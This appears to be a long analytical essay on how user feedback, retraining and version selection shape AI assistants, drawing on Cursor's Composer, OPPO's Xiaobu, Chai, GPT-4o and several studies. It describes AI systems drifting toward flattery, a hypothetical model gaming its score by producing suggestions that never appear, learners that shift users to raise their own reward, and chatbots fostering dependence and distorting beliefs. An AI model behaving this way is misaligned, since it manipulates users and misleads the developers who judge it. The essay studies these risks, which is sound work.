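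Users who stop using Composer also drop out of the data. If the most demanding programmers switch to another model, the reactions of those who remain will be more favourable, and Cursor will train the next checkpoint on those reactions.

### Compared with a recommender that learns online

Composer's loop is closer to ByteDance's recommender than to the GPT-4o updates, because Composer and the recommender both learn from live use and release the result while the same people are still working or watching. The recommender is much faster, updating every few minutes.

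A bigger difference is that the recommender has a row of weights for each user, whereas Composer has one set for everybody. One programmer's dislike of code comments therefore changes little unless many others share it. But Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations or types of work. Each version would have its own feedback loop, so two companies that started with the same Composer could end up with different ones.

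The signal is also better than a click because a programmer can run the code, so whether an edit survives depends partly on whether it works. In the terms of Hardt's theory, the data contain a large stable signal. Nobody can test the hospital cook's business plan this way. Cursor keeps the details of Composer's reward secret, so it is unknown how much of it depends on working code. Cassano says only that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" with an answer.

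That signal will change as Composer takes on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues say most users now react within an hour of a suggested edit, but they expect agents to work in the background and get feedback from the user only every few hours. That feedback would be clearer because the user would be judging a finished result. Cassano expects the interval between checkpoints will then have to grow again.

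Finally, Cursor's staff change the reward rule when they dislike its effects. The recommender models and the theory of retraining assume a fixed rule, but Cursor has changed its rule at least twice, each time altering the point towards which the model moves. Where Composer ends up therefore depends on both users' reactions and which problems the staff notice.

### Other assistants, as of December 2026

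As of December 2026, no developer of a widely used general assistant appears to have documented updating its main model's weights continually or separately for each user. The closest claim is about Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Here* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells Tesla accessories, reported that the version released in February 2026 improved every week from real-world use. AIgazine described a weekly cycle of releasing the model, collecting feedback, learning from it, and running an A/B test before the next release.

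Neither source is strong, and neither gives technical details from xAI that would show whether the weights changed each week or only the instructions and tools around them. Even if the weights did change, a weekly release to everyone would be a faster version of OpenAI's pooled retraining. Grok has also continued to appear in named versions. In November, EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reported a new one going through the usual stages of development.

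Cursor's method may eventually be used in a general assistant, because Musk's company now owns Cursor. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that Grok 4.5 was the first release since the acquisition and that the company had trained it alongside Cursor. This doesn't mean that Grok 4.5 learns from its users every few hours.

One general assistant, Xiaobu on OPPO phones, has a feedback loop much like a recommender's. When someone opens Xiaobu, it displays a few questions they might want to ask. *InitGen* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the language model that generates these questions. The model uses the person's earlier clicks, location and profile, and OPPO periodically retrains it on recent clicks from Xiaobu's users, who number more than 150 million a month. If the cook tapped a suggestion about small-business loans, her tap would be added to the history that the model uses the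 next time she opened Xiaobu, and it could also be added to the training data for everyone's suggestions.

The training counts a set of suggestions as good if the person clicked at least one of those displayed, and as bad otherwise. Heavy users would dominate such data, so OPPO gives less weight to groups that click a lot:

weight = sigmoid(average click rate − group's click rate) + 0.5

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the click rates are in percent. If the average is 1%, a group that clicks 2% of the time gets a weight of 0.77, and one that clicks 0.5% of the time gets 1.12. OPPO also trains only on a moving window of recent data, partly because repeated training on data that a model has influenced can amplify the model's biases. In a live test against the previous system, the click rate rose from 0.95% to 1.61%.

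Like Cursor's original rule for broken tool calls, OPPO's training excludes cases without a usable reaction, which here are sets of suggestions that later filters block entirely. A model could in principle avoid bad scores by writing suggestions that never appear. There is no sign that this happened, since the number of suggestions displayed rose by 17.9% in the test.

Researchers have built models whose weights change for each user. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a small Qwen3 model was trained on one user's follow-up messages. After 50 interactions, it beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons judged by that user's preferences. *WASP* (2026) generates a small set of weight changes for each person and revises it only when enough new conversation fails to fit the current set. Developers can adjust this threshold to balance how often the weights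 are updated against how closely they fit the user.

Google Research published a related method in October 2026. In its "sleep" phase, a model stops taking input and moves what it has picked up during use into its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes the method's use in Google's products as a possibility and the knowledge in the company's current models as frozen at a cutoff date.

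## Choosing which version to release

Memory and retraining both build users' reactions into the assistant. Version selection might use those reactions only to choose among finished candidates, but repeatedly choosing this way amounts to optimizing for the score used to choose, even if nobody trained a candidate on it.

### The best of five candidates

Suppose a developer makes five versions of an assistant with slightly different training recipes. It tries each on a separate group of users, scores it by how many of them come back, and releases the one with the highest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of five lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The winner brings its other traits with it:

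average change in a trait = correlation with the score × winner's lead in score

If flattery has a correlation of 0.5 with the score, the highest-scoring of five candidates is on average 0.58 standard deviations more flattering than the average candidate. If the next five candidates start from that version and vary as much as the first five, the next release adds another 0.58 on average. After five releases the expected total is 2.9 standard deviations, a level that only about one in 500 candidates like the original five would reach. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year.

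| Candidates per release | Winner's lead in score | Change in flattery per release | After five releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 6.3 |

Drift doubles when the number of releases doubles, but testing 100 candidates per release instead of five also only about doubles it. If half of the variation in test scores is due to chance, flattery changes by 0.41 per release instead of 0.58. A larger and more careful test therefore finds better candidates but also selects more strongly for anything else that raises the score.

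The correlation of 0.5 is hypothetical. It could shrink as flattery grows and people tire of it, and the drift would then stop at the level of flattery that scores best. A developer could estimate the correlation with the method in *Unveiling the Secrets of Engaging Conversations* (2024). The study collected 53 pairs of role-playing chatbots in which one kept more of its new users than the other on at least six of seven days, then looked for traits that consistently differed within the pairs. Some pairs could meet this criterion by chance. If two models were equally good and the days were independent, one would still beat the other on six or more days in one test out of eight.

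This kind of selection has shaped the public ranking on Chatbot Arena, which scores models by visitors' votes between pairs of answers. In a simulation, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a company that tested 20 private variants and published only the best could expect to score about 50 points higher than one that tested none. Testing several variants could also put a weaker family of models above a stronger one that was entered only once. In practice, only a few favoured companies could test many variants.

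### Learners that ignore the future, and a loop that doesn't

The selection described so far only favours traits that users already reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether selection can also favour systems that change their users. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. A news recommender can cause it by driving some readers away or by changing what the remaining ones want to read. The incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the system learns as though the incentive weren't there, as one would expect of a recommender that gets credit only for the next click.

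Krueger and colleagues placed short-sighted learners of this kind inside a second learning process, called an outer loop. They mostly used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. A developer does something similar when it tests several versions and builds the next ones from the winner.

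They first tried this in two very simple environments. In one, a learner plays a game against its own previous move and tries to maximize only its current reward:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward, but a learner that always defects receives −0.5 per step, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. Cooperating stands for giving something up now to have an easier user later. A learner that cares only about the present should defect, so Krueger and colleagues counted a learner as failing the test if it mostly cooperated.

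In the other environment, the learner predicts two numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if its forecast for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Raising the forecast this far adds about 0.25 to the first number's average squared error but removes later error on the second.

Learners trained by the ordinary methods almost always passed both tests without the outer loop, but often failed with population-based training and large populations. Failures were more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner to copy, and with shorter intervals between rounds of copying, which allow more rounds.

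None of the learners had to plan ahead, because the outer loop copied whichever had the higher reward, and past cooperation raised that reward. This happened even when the interval was a single step, probably because, as the table shows, a habitual cooperator is receiving 0 at any given moment and a habitual defector −0.5. A score that covers only the present can still depend on what a system did earlier. For the same reason, Q-learning, a standard method, failed in 10 of 30 runs without any outer loop, although Krueger and colleagues had to choose its starting conditions to produce this result.

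They then simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing a reader an article always raised that reader type's interest in its topic. Readers visited more often when the top article interested them more. Twenty recommenders, each a small neural network, learned only to predict which article a reader would choose. Every ten steps, the outer loop copied the most accurate ones.

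Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. At equal accuracy, selection increased the drift only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, and reduced it among weaker ones. Krueger and colleagues programmed their simulated readers to drift, so the simulation shows that selection can increase existing drift, not that real readers drift this way. The pattern also appeared only when the mix of readers changed faster than their interests.

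Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that makes its environment easier then passes the benefit on to the next learner and gains no advantage over it. In the two simple tests, this reduced failures almost to the level seen without an outer loop, although learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time in one case with ten learners and an interval of one step. It did not reduce the drift in the news service. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit that setting, because the copies become different from one another and the best behaviour in one may be wrong in another.

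The equivalent for an assistant would be to move test users to a different candidate every day. If one candidate made the hospital cook dependent on its encouragement, her extra visits would raise every candidate's score. Rotation would also hide good lasting effects, such as her learning from one candidate to check her own margins.

### When the result carries over to releases

Product releases favour versions that change users only if the test lasts long enough for changed users to affect the score. Suppose 51% of users return each day with version A throughout the test. With version B, 50% return each day in the first week, and the share rises by half a point every week as people come to rely on it.

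| Length of test | Average return with A | Average return with B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 51% | 50.25% | A |
| 5 weeks | 51% | 51% | Tie |
| 8 weeks | 51% | 51.75% | B |

The developer trained neither version to make people rely on it, but one does, and whether the developer releases that version depends only on the length of the test. In a long test, habits that the assistant created therefore also count in its favor.

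The candidates must also differ in how much they change people, and later versions must inherit those differences. If five versions all foster the same reliance, selection among them can't favor it. In this respect, releases of assistants are a weak form of population-based training. Krueger and colleagues tested populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners and found that selection produced failures only when populations were large enough and intervals short enough. A company that compares a handful of candidates every few months meets neither condition. It may therefore select mostly for traits that please people immediately, as in the example with five candidates, and only slightly for the ability to change them.

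### Chai's tests on live users

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, described how the company chose its chatbots at the time. Each new system first went through a live test of about 12 hours, which measured the average length of a conversation. If the system beat the previous best, the company ran a second test for 30 days on two groups of at least 10,000 new users and compared how many were still using the app.

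The chatbot's own weights stayed the same in these tests. It wrote four replies to each message, and a separate reward model chose the one to send. Irvine and colleagues had trained the reward model on 50 million partial conversations, without paying anyone to label them. A reply counted as good in one version if the user kept talking, and in another if the user did not press the button for a different reply. The table shows the change in a 30-day experiment, compared with no reward model.

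| The reward model predicted that the user would | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The system that lengthened conversations most kept the fewest users of the three. Under the company's usual rule, a system had to beat the record for conversation length to reach the 30-day test, so neither of the other two would have reached it if tried after this one. The day-30 figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the order of the first two rows is likely but not certain. The paper is also a rough draft, with an "X" in place of several results.

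Explicit ratings were a poorer guide. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, and reward models trained on these ratings lengthened conversations by less than 10%. An extra second of delay shortened conversations by about 3%. An engagement score therefore reflects how good an answer is, how fast it arrives and how pleasant it is to read, and choosing a version by that score selects for all three.

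Irvine and colleagues treated engagement as the goal because the product was entertainment. They did not measure whether people were better off after a month. A 30-day test is long enough to detect a habit, which the company would have counted in the chatbot's favour. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper from Chai, argued that retention might miss what matters and also measured the average time visiting users spent in conversation.

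### What OpenAI counts

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. It also says it has changed how it uses feedback since the sycophantic update and is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but it gives no details of either.

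Return rate is a better measure than time spent because it doesn't penalise an assistant for answering the cook's question in one minute. But flattery can raise return rates too. Monthly return also covers a long enough period to include the effects of changes in the user. The post does not say which of these measures decides a release, although return rates counted in favour of the flattering version in the live test of April 2025.

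Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was tracking how often people used ChatGPT before that update, having hired an audience measurement company to do so in early 2023. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told the reporters the decision was controversial because researchers had until then judged a product by how impressive it was. In October 2025, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and wrote that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

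A company-wide target doesn't prove that any particular version was chosen to meet it, but a decision in December 2025 comes closer to proof. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it added a router, a program that sent each question to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons at length. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* relays a WIRED report that OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on its cheapest subscription. An unnamed source told WIRED that the router had reduced daily active users because the slower model could take minutes to answer.

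OpenAI attributed the change to feedback that these users preferred ordinary chat. Cost is another possible reason, since the share of free users who reached the slower models had risen from under 1% to 7%. The router had also sent these users' conversations to more suitable models when there were signs of distress, and the change ended that. OpenAI responded that the fast model now scored better on safety tests. Whatever the reasons, a choice about speed and cost removed a safety feature that was part of the same system, just as releasing the version that wins a test also releases traits the test didn't measure.

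### GPT-4o goes, returns and goes again

Users can also influence which version a company offers by objecting to its choice. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it planned to remove GPT-4o. Some users protested, and within days Sam Altman said paying customers could keep the old model. He added that OpenAI would watch its usage when deciding how long to offer it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reported GPT-4o's return.

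On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said the protesters had wanted more time to move their work and had liked the model's warmth, and that their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could now pick a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the assistant's warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That figure is less conclusive than it looks, because OpenAI's own decisions kept it low. The company had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers and made a newer model the default. The size of the group also depends on whether the percentage is of daily or weekly users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put it at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If the percentage is of the 910 million weekly users that The Information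 reported in early 2026, the group is about nine times as large.

A second protest did not change the decision. Business customers kept access to GPT-4o in their custom assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI. OpenAI still offered the model to software developers, so some users set up personal versions on their own computers, which kept the rejected model in use outside the company's control.

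By then its successors had taken on some of its tone. This did not require training on users' ratings, because the staff who designed GPT-5.1 knew what people missed. The new style settings also return some of the choice to individuals. Two users of the same weights can now select different degrees of warmth, so their choices can make their assistants differ, which a single release for everyone cannot do.

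The protest also shows that users don't judge candidate versions neutrally. Some of the people who found GPT-5 cold had spent months with GPT-4o, and they objected to later models partly because of safeguards that discourage close relationships with a chatbot. Releasing a warm version now can make it harder to release a colder one later, regardless of the colder one's merits. A count of protesters can't show how far GPT-4o created this preference for warmth or attracted people who already had it.

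### What can hold selection back

The simplest countermeasure is to include the unwanted trait in the score. In the example with five candidates, suppose the developer can measure flattery perfectly and ranks candidates by

score − 0.5 × flattery

with both in standard deviations. Flattery then stops rising on average, and the winner's lead in the original score falls from 1.16 to 1.01. The developer gives up about 13% of the gain per release. A poor test of flattery protects less. If the test result has a correlation of 0.7 with real flattery, its errors are unrelated to the score, and the developer chooses the penalty that makes the ranking independent of the test result, flattery still rises by 0.32 per release, a little more than half of the original drift.

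A test that can block a release sets a limit on the measured trait. Selection continues as before below that limit, so successive releases can reach it and stay there. OpenAI's promise to let behaviour problems block a launch will work this way if staff set a fixed limit. If they compare each candidate only with the current version, a small increase can pass every time, and the limit rises with each release.

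An expert veto is the best protection against traits that nobody thought to measure, because it doesn't require a test for the problem. The staff who objected to the April 2025 update noticed its flattery before any test detected it. But when a veto matters most, it means rejecting the version that did best with users, so its value depends on whether experts can stop a release or only comment on it.

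Public complaints get quick results but can push in opposite directions. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a model because users complained that it flattered too much, and in August it brought back an earlier version of the same model after complaints that its replacement seemed cold. Both times the company acted within days in response to people who cared enough to post. Users who were content, or who did not realize anything was wrong with their answers, had far less influence.

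Competition discourages companies from releasing assistants with visible mistakes, because users can switch to another one, but it also increases the pressure to select versions by usage. Fortune (2025) reported that in December Altman declared a "code red" and told employees to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other plans, including advertising. The Information reported that growth had slowed after GPT-5's release and that OpenAI's leaders later credited the recovery to the warmer personality and better workplace skills of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Because those two changes came together, it is unclear from growth figures how much of the recovery was due to warmth. But if OpenAI believes that warmth brought users back, it has a reason to prefer the warmer candidate next time.

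## Whether users change, and whether the change reaches the next model

An assistant can drift a long way towards tastes its users already have, which may be all that happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. For a feedback loop in preferences, the assistant also has to change what its users want, and that change has to show up in the ratings, prompts or usage figures that shape the next version.

Suppose a developer makes an assistant one unit warmer and keeps it that way. Users' wish for warmth then rises by u units, and each unit of that rise makes the next version r units warmer. Over many versions, the total change approaches 1 / (1 − u × r) units. If u is 0.1 and r is 0.5, the total is about 5% larger than the original change. If both are 0.8, it is nearly three times as large. If either is zero, there is no loop. The product u × r has the same role as the feedback strength in Hardt's equation.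 The recommender papers use an assumed value for u, the strength of the first link, but researchers have now measured something close to u in several trials with chatbots.

### Do people change?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for 28 days and were told to talk to it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person a form of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a kind of conversation (any topic, a daily personal prompt or a daily impersonal one). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that does harm. The table gives the estimated differences at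 the end of the trial, adjusted for each person's starting score and daily time with the chatbot.

| Outcome (scale) | Neutral voice, compared with text | Engaging voice, compared with text | Personal topics, compared with any topic | More time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

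The first three columns compare randomly assigned groups, and the differences are very small. The last column is a correlation, because participants decided for themselves how long to talk. Heavier users also spent less time with other people, but loneliness may lead people to use a chatbot more, instead of resulting from that use. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* likewise presents its findings on long daily use and personal traits as correlations.

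Even the comparisons between groups are not purely causal, because they adjust for time spent, which the form of the chatbot affected. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen, while six minutes was about average with the engaging voice. If keen people become dependent more easily, text will look worse than voice among people who spent equal time, even if the form of the chatbot doesn't affect dependence.

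The trial could also have missed changes. It first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so the starting scores already include any change from that week. It also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain this.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about the first link because the study randomized the assistant's manner. The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal calculations, which made it more like a friend or less like one, for instance in how readily it joked or claimed to have feelings. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults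 talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

In the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had come to find the friendly versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. People who had spent the month with a friendly version were 5.8 points more inclined to seek companionship from AI in future, adjusting for their answers at the start. They also felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended. A single conversation had no detectable effect on the wish for companionship. The assistant's behaviour therefore changed what people wanted, but modestly and only with repeated use.

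Kirk and colleagues also classified each person by whether they came to like the assistant more or less and to want it more or less, measuring wanting by sadness at the end of conversations. They regard wanting it more while liking it less as a sign of dependency, and 23% of people showed this pattern. That share is less alarming than it sounds, because wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%, so about 28% would have shown both even if the two trends were unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a friendly version instead of a cold one. The month of friendly conversation had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

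Notes can change an assistant's answers, but in two experiments memory did little to strengthen such effects on users. Kirk and colleagues gave a random half of the versions access to earlier chats and found mostly null results, although people whose assistant had memory saw it as slightly more of a friend (3 points out of 100). *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested memory more directly. Over five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot that had summaries of their earlier sessions, a profile from a questionnaire, or neither. Participants clearly noticed the personalization, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot, report sharing more, or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

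Closeness instead rose by about 0.15 points a session in all three groups, from an average near 4. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to repeated exposure, which is plausible, but the topic also changed every day and there was no group without a chatbot. After the five days, participants found it more acceptable for people to share intimate information with AI and to seek friendship, care and advice from it. On seeking advice, the group whose chatbot had memory shifted less than the others, whereas amplification would predict a larger shift.

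That group was also less willing to take the chatbot's advice after the first session, before the chatbot had anything to remember, so memory can't explain this. The cause is probably the instructions to personalize, which the group without personalization did not have. Jain and colleagues suspected that such instructions explained much of the effect of their memory profiles.

One result suggests that memory may lead people to disclose more, which would give the software more to remember and could make its later answers even more personal. The number of personal details people revealed rose by about 0.16 per session without memory and 0.25 with it. The analysis was exploratory, and the difference in average disclosure over the five days narrowly missed statistical significance.

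None of these trials measured whether people came to prefer agreement, the change that would matter most for the hospital cook. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic advice made people less inclined to act generously in conflicts with others. This shows a change in users, but not that exposure to flattery makes them want more of it.

### Does the change reach the developer's data?

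The trial by Kirk and colleagues implies that the effect of users' changes on the next model depends on what the developer measures. Ratings from people in their fourth week would favour the friendly version by about a third as much as ratings from their first day, so a developer who trained on the later ratings would make the next model less friendly than one who trained on the first-day ratings. A developer who counted visits might instead make it friendlier, if users' growing wish for companionship brought them back. The trial could not test this, because participants followed a fixed schedule.

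The joint work by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab suggests another reason why a change in users might not reach the next model. An automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions found that emotional engagement was rare and that, even among heavy users of voice mode, a small group accounted for most of it. A large change in so few people would be hard to see in an average. Training on pooled data could still pick up the change if those people rated far more answers than others, or if their conversations had recognizable features, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

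Sharma and colleagues had language models classify real Claude conversations by whether they could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, 0.076% had severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Most conversations that distorted beliefs grew worse as the user sought confirmation, received it and built on it. This looks like a loop inside a single chat, though some of these users might have escalated whatever the assistant replied.

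Such conversations had an above-average thumbs-up rate overall, but the rate varied with the kind of harm. It was above average where users had visibly adopted a false belief, and far below average where they had acted on the assistant's words in a way that did not reflect their values, often with signs of regret. Training the next model on these ratings can therefore correct harm that users notice before they rate, but it rewards harm they don't notice. Because each rating applies to a whole conversation, the ratings also cannot show whether the same user would have preferred a more careful answer.

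A thumbs-up affects the next model only if training uses it. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited distorting answers, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to pick the best answer from larger and larger sets. Selecting from larger sets did not change the share of distorting answers much, so the preference model neither amplified nor discouraged the tendency to favour such answers that appears in raw ratings. For that step, r looks close to zero, although the prompts were artificial and the program that graded the answers was inconsistent.

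### Why a trend in the logs is not enough

Sharma and colleagues also classified more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A loop between users and models would produce this trend, but so would several other causes.

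A shift towards riskier topics explains only part of the rise, because the share also rose within those topics. People may have become more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles, which could itself be an effect of using it. Or the people who rate answers may have changed. For example, suppose 30 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 400 are complaints about simple failures. If a better model cuts those complaints to 100, the worrying share rises from 3% to 4.3%, although there are still only 30 worrying conversations. Sharma and colleagues consider such explanations and do not attribute the rise to a single cause. They analysed each conversation separately, so they could not follow one person from month to month.

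*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared WildChat prompts from April 2023 to May 2024 across periods, groups of users and places. Its main measure, MAUVE, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when collections of text are more alike. Seegmiller and Preum then fine-tuned three open models on each of 27 sets of prompts and answers, producing 81 models trained on 4.68 million prompts in total. GPT-4o judged whether each model's answers were better than those of an "oracle" model trained on data from the same source as the test prompts.

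| Training and test prompts differ by | Average likeness (MAUVE) | Model lost to the oracle | Model beat the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Group of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Two random samples of the same prompts scored 0.96, so prompts did change over time. Such changes can reach a model, because models trained on different periods gave measurably different answers. But the difference over time was modest, with the oracle winning about 54% of comparisons when ties are left out. Seegmiller and Preum report an average loss rate of 73% across all three kinds of shift, but most of that comes from differences between groups and places.

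The gap between the rows could have other causes. In the comparisons over time, the oracle's training data came from a pool that included the earlier model's months, so the two models' training data had much in common. WildChat's answers also came from several OpenAI models. A model trained on one group's conversations may have learned from better answers as well as from different questions, and the test cannot separate these effects.

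Prompts from different places differed so much that a growing share of users from one region would create an overall trend even if no individual changed. Seegmiller and Preum also used internet addresses as stand-ins for users, and one address can belong to a household or change hands. In a small sample of prompts that they read, later ones tended to be longer and to give more explicit instructions about format. Experienced users may have learned from the assistant to write that way. Yet one of the later examples asks for detailed prompts for the image generator Midjourney, so that user's style changed because of another product.

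### Leaving some users on the old version

A developer could separate these causes by randomly choosing some existing users to stay on the old version when it releases a new one. Both groups would live through the same news and seasons, and neither would include new arrivals. Suppose the developer tracks the share of messages that ask for reassurance, with these invented results:

| Users | Share of messages that ask for reassurance |
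|---|---|
| Everyone, just before the release | 10% |
| Everyone, three months later | 16% |
| Existing users who received the new version | 15% |
| Existing users who stayed on the old version | 12% |

If the group on the old version is too small to affect the total, new arrivals account for one point of the six-point rise. Another two points would have come without the release, from world events, new uses or continued use of the old assistant. The new version caused the remaining three.

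That three-point difference doesn't prove that people changed, because they may be asking for more reassurance only in response to the new version's answers. To find out, the developer would have to give both groups the same model and compare them again. If the shares were then 14% and 13%, one point of the difference would have remained after the switch. Even that point might come from notes the software saved under the new version, so the developer should also turn memory off for a random half of each group. Surveys outside the chat would show whether people's views had changed or only their messages. Surveying a group that used no assistant, and so sent no messages to compare, could also reveal the effect of the old version.

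Testing whether the change reaches the next model requires an experiment on models. The developer could train two copies of the next version with the same recipe, one on each group's conversations and ratings, and compare how the copies answer the same questions. It could also run its next A/B test separately in the two groups. If people who had used the warmer version chose a warmer candidate than the others did, their changed tastes would be influencing the release decision. The trials by Kirk and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues cover the first half of this design, but neither included training a new model on what participants wrote.

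Keeping people on an old version prolongs their exposure if that version turns out to be harmful, as it would have for anyone left on the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The study would also need many people. Akbulut and colleagues calculated that 380 per group would give at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. The required number is proportional to the inverse square of the effect size, so detecting an effect of 0.05 would take about 13,700 per group. A study of that size would be expensive for a university, but it would not be much larger than Chai's 30-day tests on live users.
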